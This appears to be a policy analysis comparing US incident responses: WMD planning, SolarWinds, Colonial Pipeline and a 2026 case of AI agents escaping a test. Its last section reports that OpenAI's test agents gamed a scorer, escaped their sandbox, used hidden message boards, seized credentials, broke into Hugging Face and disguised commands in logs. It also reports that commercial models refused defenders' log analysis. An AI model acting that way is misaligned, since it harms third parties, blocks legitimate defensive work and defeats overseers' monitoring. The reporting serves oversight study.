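A shared plan also depends on each agency knowing its own part. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department’s Preparation to Respond to a WMD Incident* (2010) examined whether the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, knew its part. The review covered chemical, biological and radioactive weapons. The inspectors compared the department's plans with national policy, analyzed FBI data on exercises and looked closely at field offices around Washington, D.C.

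They concluded that the FBI was prepared but the Justice Department as a whole was not. The FBI had response plans, handbooks and a directorate for weapons of mass destruction, and it trained every new agent on these weapons. Its field offices took part in at least 936 exercises on them between fiscal years 2005 and 2009, according to records from 45 of the 56 offices. That count measures activity better than readiness, and the FBI did not consistently write up what went wrong in its exercises, which made the faults harder to find and fix.

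Elsewhere, the inspectors found that the department's plan for critical incidents dated from May 1996 and did not mention weapons of mass destruction. Its policies relied on a crisis management committee and a legal support group, neither of which existed. No single person was in charge. In August 2009 the Deputy Attorney General had told four offices to name one senior official each, but the inspectors thought this would leave responsibility divided because each official would still report to a different boss.

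The Justice Department's worst gap was in its help for overwhelmed local police. National policy made the department responsible for coordinating federal officers after a disaster to patrol streets, direct traffic and control access to the site. The department gave the task to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). By April 2010, ATF had left unfilled 6 of 13 headquarters positions dedicated to the work and had trained field staff only in hurricane-prone states. It also had no catalog of the people and equipment it could send, partly because other agencies had not fully answered its requests.

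In the Washington area, the inspectors asked 12 field office managers about this duty. Six knew of it, and three knew that ATF was in charge. Officials from ATF, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Marshals Service said they would support the FBI if there were an attack, but they were not familiar with its response plan and had not asked to see it. The FBI's Washington office had taken part in 29 exercises over the five years, but the department's other components had joined none of them. Because these offices often work together on inaugurations and state visits, offices in other cities were unlikely to be better prepared.

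The inspectors made five recommendations. They asked the department to put one person or office in charge, bring its plans into line with national policy, make its components do the same, and check that the components trained, practiced and corrected problems. They also asked it to prepare for its public safety duty and reconsider whether ATF should have that duty. The 2019 edition of the National Response Framework still named ATF as coordinator.

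The review is old, and it examined paperwork, training and staffing rather than performance in an attack. It still shows that a lead agency can be ready while the handoffs around it are not. The FBI had practiced finding the device, but other Justice Department officers, who would have to keep order after an explosion, did not know the FBI's plan.

### GAO on planning for a nuclear explosion

FEMA had the opposite problem. It had a long list of things to do and no power to make others do them. When Jenkins testified in 2008, DHS had revised its statement of who should do what in a disaster, but it was still writing the operational guides for federal agencies and had not finished an inventory of what those agencies could provide. DHS issued a strategy on improvised nuclear devices in April 2010, and in 2012 FEMA published a plan to carry it out, with more than 300 recommended actions.

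GAO later examined that plan in an audit of readiness for disasters that come without notice. HSToday's *Emergency Response Capability Gaps Hindering Preparation for No-Notice Catastrophic Attacks* reports that the auditors found the September 2013 revision lacked specific time frames, milestones and estimates of the resources needed to close each gap. Without those, nobody could tell whether the work was on schedule. DHS agreed, and FEMA began building a system to track progress. But DHS noted that FEMA cannot compel other federal agencies to report on their corrective actions. Those agencies have most of the skills needed after a nuclear explosion, so FEMA's system will be incomplete unless they choose to report.

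### The end of the DHS weapons office

Until 2026, DHS also had a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. According to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*, the department created it in 2018 by merging two existing offices, and it had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. Its work on detection equipment, intelligence, training and advice to state and local officials came before an attack, and it did not run the federal response.

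The office was vulnerable because its legal authority was temporary. *Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Shutdown Impacts* (2026) explains that the office was due to expire on December 21, 2023, and that only successive funding laws extended it, so its authority ended when funding lapsed. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed dismantling the office. Its assistant secretary from 2023 to 2025 argued against this in The Hill article *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, warning of attacks such as a drone swarm spraying chemicals over a stadium.

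Congress sided with the administration. Since 2007 it had barred DHS from using its general power to reorganize itself without permission (Painter, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, 2026). *Public Law 119–86* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which the President signed on April 30, made an exception that let DHS distribute the office's functions according to a table in an accompanying statement. That statement, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, divides about $375 million as follows.

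| New holder | Duties | Funding for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | Training and exercises, the Securing the Cities program, biological support, operational support | $216.7 million |
| Office of the Secretary | Risk assessment, design of the national detection system, disease surveillance | $57.2 million |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, new detectors, forensics | $54.4 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation monitors at ports of entry, and other detectors | $42.1 million |
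| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard and Secret Service | Handheld and portable detectors | $4.6 million |

More than half of the money went to FEMA, which had been on the response side of the old division. FEMA now does some prevention work too, because Securing the Cities helps local police detect nuclear and radiological material before anyone can use it. This could bring prevention and response closer, since the agency that equips police to search for the material would also plan the relief. But it also puts a program that depends on close ties with detectives inside an agency whose staff mostly deal with floods and storms.

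Congress told the Secretary to appoint a single coordinator for the whole department, and to brief the appropriations committees within 90 days on how DHS would keep the work from declining. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) approves of moving the border monitors and the training, but argues that a career civil servant will have less influence in the department than an assistant secretary had. That influence matters most when two DHS agencies disagree over equipment or money, because the coordinator does not run either of them. Coyle also wants Congress to rewrite the part of the US Code that still describes the old office.

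FEMA received these duties while it was losing people. In January 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported cuts to FEMA's on-call contract staff, some of whom may help oversee nuclear plant operations. In August, GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) warned that staff reductions and a lack of planning may affect the agency's readiness for its mission. *DHS secretary defends smaller FEMA workforce after judge challenges 50% staffing cut* (Heckman, 2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in September that DHS had unlawfully ordered FEMA to halve its workforce. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin defended a smaller FEMA and said that investment in technology would help it manage. Technology may speed up claims and payments, but sheltering a city after a nuclear explosion would still take large numbers of trained people.

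The Energy Department has shrunk as well. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the NNSA has lost more staff than it recently gained and has cut back its oversight of nuclear material security. The finding covers the agency as a whole, and NEST teams were working at public events that same summer. But guarding the material comes before every step in the sequence, and if nobody noticed a theft, the FBI would not get a tip.

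## SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, two cyber incidents with several lead agencies

Federal plans for nuclear incidents start with a tip, but a cyberattack often first comes to light when a company discovers intruders already in its network. Investigators and repair crews then have to start work at the same time on the same machines. The company owns those machines and usually decides what happens to them.

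President Obama issued PPD-41, his July 2016 directive on cyber incidents, for cases with several lead agencies. Two later attacks tested it. In December 2020 a private security firm discovered that spies had used software from the company SolarWinds to enter the networks of other organizations, including federal agencies. In May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, and gas stations along the East Coast ran out of fuel.

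### Three jobs with three leaders

President Obama's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) required federal agencies to do three jobs at the same time and named a lead agency for each in serious incidents.

- Threat response means investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence, identifying the attacker and disrupting the attack. The Justice Department leads it through the FBI.
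- Asset response means helping the victim protect its systems and limit the damage, and working out who else may be at risk. DHS leads it through a center that is now part of CISA.
- Intelligence support means combining what agencies know about the threat and finding the gaps. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, leads it.

A federal agency that is the victim of an incident has a fourth job, managing the effects on its own work, staff and customers. When the victim is a company, the government "typically will not play a role" in that job. This exception was very important in the Colonial case.

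Unlike the rules of the 1990s, PPD-41 gives no agency an overall lead that it could hand to another, so the agencies must keep each other informed throughout an incident. Whichever agency first hears of an incident must rapidly notify the others concerned, although Obama set no deadline. The duties of the FBI and CISA also overlap. Both look for further victims, and each may have information the other needs.

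In an incident likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies can form a cyber unified coordination group, a temporary body to run the federal response together. Senior officials of the National Security Council can order a group, and two or more agencies can request one. The government must form one if the attack affects a company that DHS has identified as running infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic. The three lead agencies normally belong to the group, along with the agency responsible for the affected industry, and states, companies and foreign governments may take part. The group has no command authority, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment, as under the 2003 order on domestic incidents.

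Obama also gave the victim a say in who else learns of an attack. Federal responders protect the details and generally leave it to the affected company to notify other companies and the public. Companies may be more willing to ask for help on those terms, but a company that keeps quiet can leave similar firms exposed to the same attacker.

MeriTalk reported that Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, said the directive would help answer a question she heard too often from companies and citizens: "who do I call for help?" There was still more than one agency to call, and Obama told the Justice Department and DHS to publish a fact sheet explaining how to contact each of them.

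### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organizations monitor and manage their networks. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review of the federal response, dates the first breach of SolarWinds' own network to as early as January 2019, based on an account from the company's chief executive. The government later identified the attacker as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which used Orion to get into the networks of several federal agencies. Those agencies ran the compromised software for months.

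FireEye, a private security firm, found the intrusion while investigating a break-in to its own network, in which attackers stole the tools it used to test its clients' defenses. It announced the theft on December 8, 2020. It traced the break-in to SolarWinds' Orion software, told SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings on December 13. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion the same day. On December 16, the FBI, CISA and ODNI announced that they had formed a unified coordination group, with support from the National Security Agency.

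The agencies took eight days to organize after FireEye's first announcement, and three days after it published its findings. By then the attackers had been at work for almost two years. FireEye was an unusual victim because its business was finding intruders. An ordinary company might have missed the intrusion, or might have kept quiet about it, since no general federal law required companies to tell CISA.

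The government formed a second group within months, after Microsoft reported in March 2021 that attackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The White House later blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The second group had the same members as the first, but according to those agencies it involved several private companies more fully than earlier groups had. Their involvement mattered because the companies had made the software and could see attacks on many customers at once.

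Officials told GAO that working with companies made their own response more efficient, and that a single forum for agencies and companies improved coordination. But they found that sharing information between agencies was "often slow, difficult, and time consuming". The evidence was also uneven, because some agencies had preserved much more data than others. An agency that has deleted its network records may never learn when an intruder got in or what the intruder took. These lessons come from after-action reports and interviews, so they are better evidence of where officials met obstacles than of how long those obstacles delayed the response.

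Contracts caused some of the delay. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators in February 2021 that the company's federal contracts prevented it from telling one agency that attackers had breached another. Microsoft had to notify each breached agency separately and ask it to inform the rest of the government. In May 2021 President Biden ordered officials to remove such contract terms and to set common rules for keeping network records. GAO thought the order could help with both problems if agencies carried it out effectively.

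### Colonial's first five days

Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from Gulf Coast refineries as far as New York Harbor and supplies nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. On May 7, 2021, DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia, attacked the company with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays.

Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, gave the most detailed account of what followed. He described the first morning to a House committee in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021). The day before, he had answered questions from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which published the hearing as *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). The table combines his testimony with what CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told the Senate committee in May.

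| Date and time | What happened | Time since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| May 7, just before 5:00 a.m. | An employee finds the ransom note | |
| May 7, 5:55 to 6:10 a.m. | Staff shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline | About an hour |
| May 7, morning | Colonial calls the FBI's Atlanta office | "Within hours" |
| May 7, just after noon | CISA joins a call with Colonial and the FBI | About 7 hours |
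| May 7, during the day | The Energy Department becomes Colonial's channel to other agencies | Less than a day |
| May 8 | Colonial pays the ransom | One day |
| May 11 | CISA tells senators that it still lacks technical details | Four days |
| May 12, evening | The pipelines begin returning to service | Five and a half days |

Colonial Pipeline told the FBI first, and the FBI told CISA. The duty to notify other agencies rapidly worked here, at least for the first message. The FBI also transferred the case internally because its DarkSide specialists worked in California.

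Wales told senators that he did not think Colonial would have contacted CISA if the FBI had not, CyberScoop reported. Blount replied a month later that the company would have called, but had not needed to because the FBI had promised that morning to bring CISA into the next conversation. Their disagreement can't be settled, but it shows how little CISA could count on hearing from a company directly.

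A more serious problem was that CISA received little information after it joined the call. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that four days into the shutdown, the agency lacked key information it could have used to tell others how to detect and stop the same ransomware. According to Utility Dive, Wales called the wait unsurprising because the responders had been working only since the weekend.

Blount's testimony points to two other reasons technical details may have moved slowly. He said CISA's notices drew on evidence that the FBI "was comfortable seeing released to the public". And Mandiant, then part of FireEye, held much of the evidence. Colonial had hired Mandiant to investigate and help restore its systems, and Mandiant needed Colonial's permission to share its findings with CISA. Colonial had given that permission by the June hearing.

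The FBI's caution may have helped investigators recover part of the ransom. Colonial had paid 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million, and on June 7 the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of them. Blount thought that working quietly with investigators from the start may have contributed to the recovery. A detailed technical warning to the public could have revealed to the criminals how much the investigators knew.

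Colonial decided on its own to pay the ransom. The FBI and CISA advise victims against paying because payment encourages more attacks. Blount knew their position but believed that nobody from the FBI had discussed a ransom with his staff on the first day. The company had practiced for cyberattacks in discussion-based tabletop exercises, but its emergency plan did not cover ransom. Blount kept the payment as confidential as possible, partly to avoid publicity for the attackers.

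### How locked computers emptied gas stations

The attackers had locked the company's business computers, but Colonial itself shut down the pipelines because its staff did not know how far the intruders had reached and feared that the ransomware would spread to the separate system that controls them. By the June hearing, Mandiant had not confirmed any evidence that the attackers had entered that system, but the precaution was reasonable given what the staff knew at six in the morning.

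The pipeline has about 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C. According to Blount, the whole system had been down only once before, for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000. Drivers did not know how long the shutdown would last and panic-bought fuel, which emptied stations faster. Blount described people fighting in line and filling garbage bags with gasoline. He worried most about ambulances and other emergency services, and about what a longer shutdown would do to airports.

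Neither the FBI nor CISA could do much about this, because neither had tanker trucks or any power over the rules for fuel and freight. The FBI could pursue DarkSide, and CISA could warn other pipeline companies. PPD-41 did not fill the gap. It had the agency responsible for an industry coordinate the government's efforts to understand how an attack might affect business, and otherwise left a private company's operations and customers to the company. That division makes sense when an attack harms mainly the victim, but it did not suit a company whose customers included much of the East Coast.

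The White House made the Energy Department the lead federal agency for the Colonial Pipeline incident. On the first day, Colonial had begun calling its regulators one by one, including the agencies for pipeline safety and energy markets. The Energy Department replaced those calls with a single regular briefing that the other agencies joined. Agencies used the information from the briefings to let truck drivers work longer hours and carry more fuel. The Energy Department does not set those limits, so its role as lead was to inform the agencies that do.

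Blount told both committees that this arrangement had helped, and he recommended that the government name a single point of contact for such attacks and give it enough staff. A company in an emergency benefits from having fewer people to brief. But a single contact does not combine the agencies' legal powers, and Colonial still had two channels. It worked with the FBI and CISA on the investigation and with the Energy Department on restoring the fuel supply.

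The agencies dealing with the shortage wanted to know when fuel would flow again, which depended on Colonial's search of its own network for malicious software. During the search, employees ran some local lines by hand, read pressure gauges in the field and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline. If the search had taken another week, the agencies would have needed to know early, and only Colonial could have told them.

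### The two attacks on the checklist

Both attacks fell under PPD-41, but they went wrong at different points.

| Part | SolarWinds | Colonial Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A private firm found the attack almost two years after it began | The victim called the FBI within hours, and the FBI brought in CISA |
| Information and evidence | Agencies shared slowly and had preserved different amounts of data | CISA lacked technical details on the fourth day |
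| Control | Each customer had to disconnect its own software; CISA could order only civilian agencies to do so | Colonial decided when to shut down, whether to pay and when to restart |
| Lead responsibility | The FBI, CISA and ODNI shared it in a unified coordination group | The FBI and CISA dealt with the attack, and the Energy Department with the fuel shortage |

In both cases a private company gave the first notice, and technical details spread more slowly than news of the attack. The agencies also relied on private firms for much of what they learned, because FireEye, its Mandiant unit and Microsoft did much of the investigating.

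The two incidents differed most in the effect of containment. The SolarWinds attackers were spying, so disconnecting the software reduced the harm, but it was hard to reach every organization that used it. Colonial could isolate its systems within an hour, but doing so caused the fuel shortage. A company that shuts itself down to stop an attack may therefore create work for agencies that don't yet know about the attack.

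### The 2022 reporting law

After the two attacks, Congress stopped relying on companies to report cyber incidents voluntarily. The President signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on March 15, 2022, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act requires organizations that provide essential services, such as energy and telecommunications, to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. States have since passed similar reporting laws for AI developers.

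The law addresses the complaint Wales made in 2021, because a covered company would have to report to CISA even if it had already called the FBI. It would have changed less in the Colonial case than the politics suggest. The 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen early on Monday, May 10, about two and a half days after CISA joined the call. Colonial would have had to report the ransom to CISA by May 9. CISA might still have lacked the technical details it wanted, since Blount testified that a victim needs days to see what has happened inside its own systems.

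SolarWinds shows another limit of the deadline. It starts when the victim has reason to believe that something has happened, so it cannot shorten the time before anyone notices. It could help afterwards, when similar reports from several victims let CISA recognize a single campaign.

These duties do not apply yet because CISA has not finished the rule that would put them into effect. CISA's April 2024 proposal would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less paperwork and a closer fit with other federal reporting rules. The last request has some merit, since Colonial had to contact several regulators on the day of the attack. But a narrower scope would give CISA fewer reports to compare.

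CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. In February 2026 it announced a new round of public meetings but had to postpone them when DHS ran out of funding. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that the meetings took place in June. In late September, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

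The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Mascellino wrote that until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. But the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, ordered pipeline companies to do so in May 2021, weeks after the Colonial attack. Other organizations can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from disclosure.

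More reports will help only if CISA has the staff to read them. In September the agency was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, according to Geller (2026). The wider problem that GAO found after SolarWinds has also persisted. In November GAO published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), for which it gathered experts to discuss the use of AI in cyber defense. Several of them named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges.

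On November 9 CISA introduced a more detailed form for reporting incidents. The form records whether an incident involved malicious software, hacking, deception of staff or an insider, and describes the attackers' behavior in terms security specialists already share. CISA expects better data to help it connect incidents that look unrelated, as the first signs of the SolarWinds campaign might have. CISA did not say in its announcement whether companies would use the same form under the new rule.

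## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face in 2026, one incident investigated by two companies

In July 2026 the attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was running on its own computers. OpenAI could have stopped them by ending a test, whereas the victims of the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks could not reach the spies and criminals responsible. But OpenAI did not learn until July 20 that its agents had broken into another company more than a week earlier.

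An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions on a computer to complete a task. OpenAI was testing its agents with ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. To see their full ability, OpenAI left out some of the safeguards in its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without direct access to the internet. While looking for ways to cheat on the test, they escaped and attacked Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. Their escape made this an AI control incident, an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and thereby breaks limits its operator set.

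OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, has the most detailed chronology. The table shows how slowly knowledge of the incident spread.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team |
| June 27 | An alert leads to the ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | OpenAI's on-call responders |
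| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service | OpenAI's incident leaders |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from about July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it | The public |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | Both companies, neither seeing the connection |
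| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test | OpenAI's security team |
| July 20 | The companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

In May the agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. By the end of the month they were using it as a message board and as a route to the internet. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw some instances of agents reaching the internet. OpenAI later found that on May 26 agents had also used the exposed accounts of Hugging Face customers to set up small programs on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting that episode to the July attack. But if someone had promptly followed up on what the team saw, Hugging Face might have heard about OpenAI's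 agents six weeks before they broke in.

On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious traffic. The responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a path into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI has given no reason for that advice. A likely explanation is that people expect a hacking test to produce hacking, so alarming activity can look like a sign that the test is working.

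The agents' heavy use crashed the service late on July 4. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 6 they reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes the software. The rebuilt service no longer contained the agents' messages, and OpenAI resumed cyber tests on July 7. By the next day agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

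A report of the weakness in JFrog's software reached the right organization within a day because security researchers customarily report such flaws to the maker. There was no obvious place to report the agents' behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that the behavior did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents, and that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not grasp what the agents' messages meant. They repaired the software that the agents had exploited, then let the same kind of agents back in.

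At least two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board before July 5, the team in May and the responders in June, but the people deciding whether to restart the tests did not have this information or did not understand its importance. In 2001, CDC similarly missed the meaning of what it heard about the anthrax powder. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, concedes that they should have.

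### Hugging Face's investigation

Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents running an unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released the same month, repeated parts of it.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort real security warnings from routine noise. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, called the attacker an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know which model powered it. The agents had moved through the company's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes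 on any day of the week.

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Reading them by hand would have taken days, so investigators used AI agents, which took hours to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Most of the actions had failed, according to the company's longer account from late July, covered in Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Investigators still had to go through the failures to find the few actions that had worked.

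### AI models that refused to help the victim

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines.

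The refusals put the victim at a disadvantage because OpenAI's agents were attacking without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers face, while the defenders' models still had theirs. A safeguard that checks only the text of a request has little evidence of the sender's intent, because an investigator asking what a piece of malicious code does may send the same code as someone who wants to improve it. Hugging Face did not argue for removing safeguards, and it reported its experience to the model providers.

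Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a model they can run themselves chosen and tested before an attack occurs. Running the model themselves also keeps sensitive material in-house. The logs contained credentials, and sending them to a commercial model would have given those credentials to another company. If Hugging Face had used one of OpenAI's models, the evidence would have gone to the company whose agents had carried out the attack.

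Running a large model takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, which an AI company like Hugging Face has but a hospital or town government usually lacks. For those organizations, it may be more practical for providers to vet defenders in advance and give them models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI already had such a program, Trusted Access for Cyber, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the two companies had connected the attack to OpenAI's agents, which was too late for the first analysis. An organization would have to apply before an emergency, possibly to several providers, since one company's approval does not change another's safeguards.

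A company that cannot analyze its logs quickly also has little to hand off to the FBI or CISA beyond the news that an incident occurred. In the Colonial Pipeline case, CISA lacked technical details on the fourth day, and an attack by AI agents can produce far more material to sort.

### How the companies found the connection

OpenAI received its first notice of the attack from Hugging Face's July 16 announcement. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer", to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

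By then, OpenAI had twice traced trouble on its own network to its agents, and Hugging Face had just described an attack by a swarm of AI agents. Someone who knew about both would probably have wondered whether they were related. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote after the announcement that his company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. But a victim with only a suspicion has to ask each lab in turn or find an agency that will do it.

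On July 19 OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity involving the company's internal software service. The agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems by then, and those actions had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out about the break-in.

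The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. The investigators contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could see what its agents had done on its own systems, and Hugging Face could see what the attacker had done on its servers, so they needed to combine their evidence to identify the attacker.

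The sources disagree slightly about these contacts. Reuters reported that the companies did not communicate about the breach until around July 20, in a story CTech carried as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. OpenAI's report includes the July 17 message. Both can be right if Reuters' sources did not count a customer's inquiry. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but declined to identify them.

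OpenAI then had to stop the agents without destroying evidence. Staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the software service that the agents had used for messages. They also preserved the files in the outside account before removing them from public view. By July 23 OpenAI had shut down the work involving the research model's family and blocked access to the models, but staff found another copy and shut it down on July 29.

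The agents had also broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and launched part of the Hugging Face attack from there. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported on July 28 that Modal's technology chief had confirmed this. Modal's own platform remained secure. In updates to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services in connection with the Hugging Face attack, and a few more from other tests. It was still notifying the services' owners on July 28. The agents had been using one of the accounts since July 9, and OpenAI could not have warned the account's owner about the connection before July 20.

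### Who told the government

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first known notice to a government body. It wrote in its July 16 disclosure that it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies", without naming them or giving a date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI alerted the company. If so, the FBI first heard about the attack between about July 13 and July 20, from a company that did not know who the attacker was.

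The FBI declined to comment to Reuters, Fox Business and Fortune, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened a formal investigation. On July 29, Forlini still considered it unclear whether and when Hugging Face had told the FBI. Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor the Reuters story mentions CISA. PPD-41 obliges the FBI to pass reports of such incidents to the other agencies concerned, as it did for Colonial. CISA would have had a clear reason to get involved because the agents had also used accounts on other services whose owners needed a warning.

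On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The official did not say who had briefed Kratsios or when. The statement is therefore weak evidence of a private warning, because the incident was already public by then.

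It is not publicly known when OpenAI itself first told a government body about the incident. Its account of the initial response names Hugging Face, JFrog, the security firm CrowdStrike and two research organizations, but no government agency. It may have told officials without saying so publicly. According to Axios, OpenAI was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model, so it was already dealing with officials on another matter. The next section covers whether any law required OpenAI to report the incident.

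The timing and recipient of OpenAI's report would have mattered. From July 20, only OpenAI could tell the FBI that the attacker was a test it was already shutting down. Without that information, the FBI could have spent days looking for a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI's public announcement a day later limited the harm a missing private notice could have done, but another company might wait much longer to go public.

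On July 31, after the announcement, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. They were concerned that it had seemingly failed to detect and disrupt the activity in real time. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they also noted that safeguards can keep defenders from using AI models for security work.

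In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation. He asked for internal communications and the reasoning behind OpenAI's decisions by October 1, Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. He also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue". OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

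Their demands could reveal internal records that the company left out of its report. The demands also give OpenAI's lawyers a reason to be careful about what its engineers write down or tell others.

### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two research organizations to study the agents' behavior. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two people, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, sent one. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days instead of the two initially planned. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

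Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI had announced on July 21 that its models were after the test's solutions, and this became a common belief. But the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and most of their activity aimed at fooling it. An investigator relying on the July explanation would have looked first at which test answers the attackers had taken, and might have missed their interest in the scoring system.

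The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. They successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI concluded that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Even so, future investigators may need records that the agents cannot write to. A chain of custody like the one for the anthrax letters begins only when someone collects the evidence, and in an AI control incident the attacker may have altered it before then.

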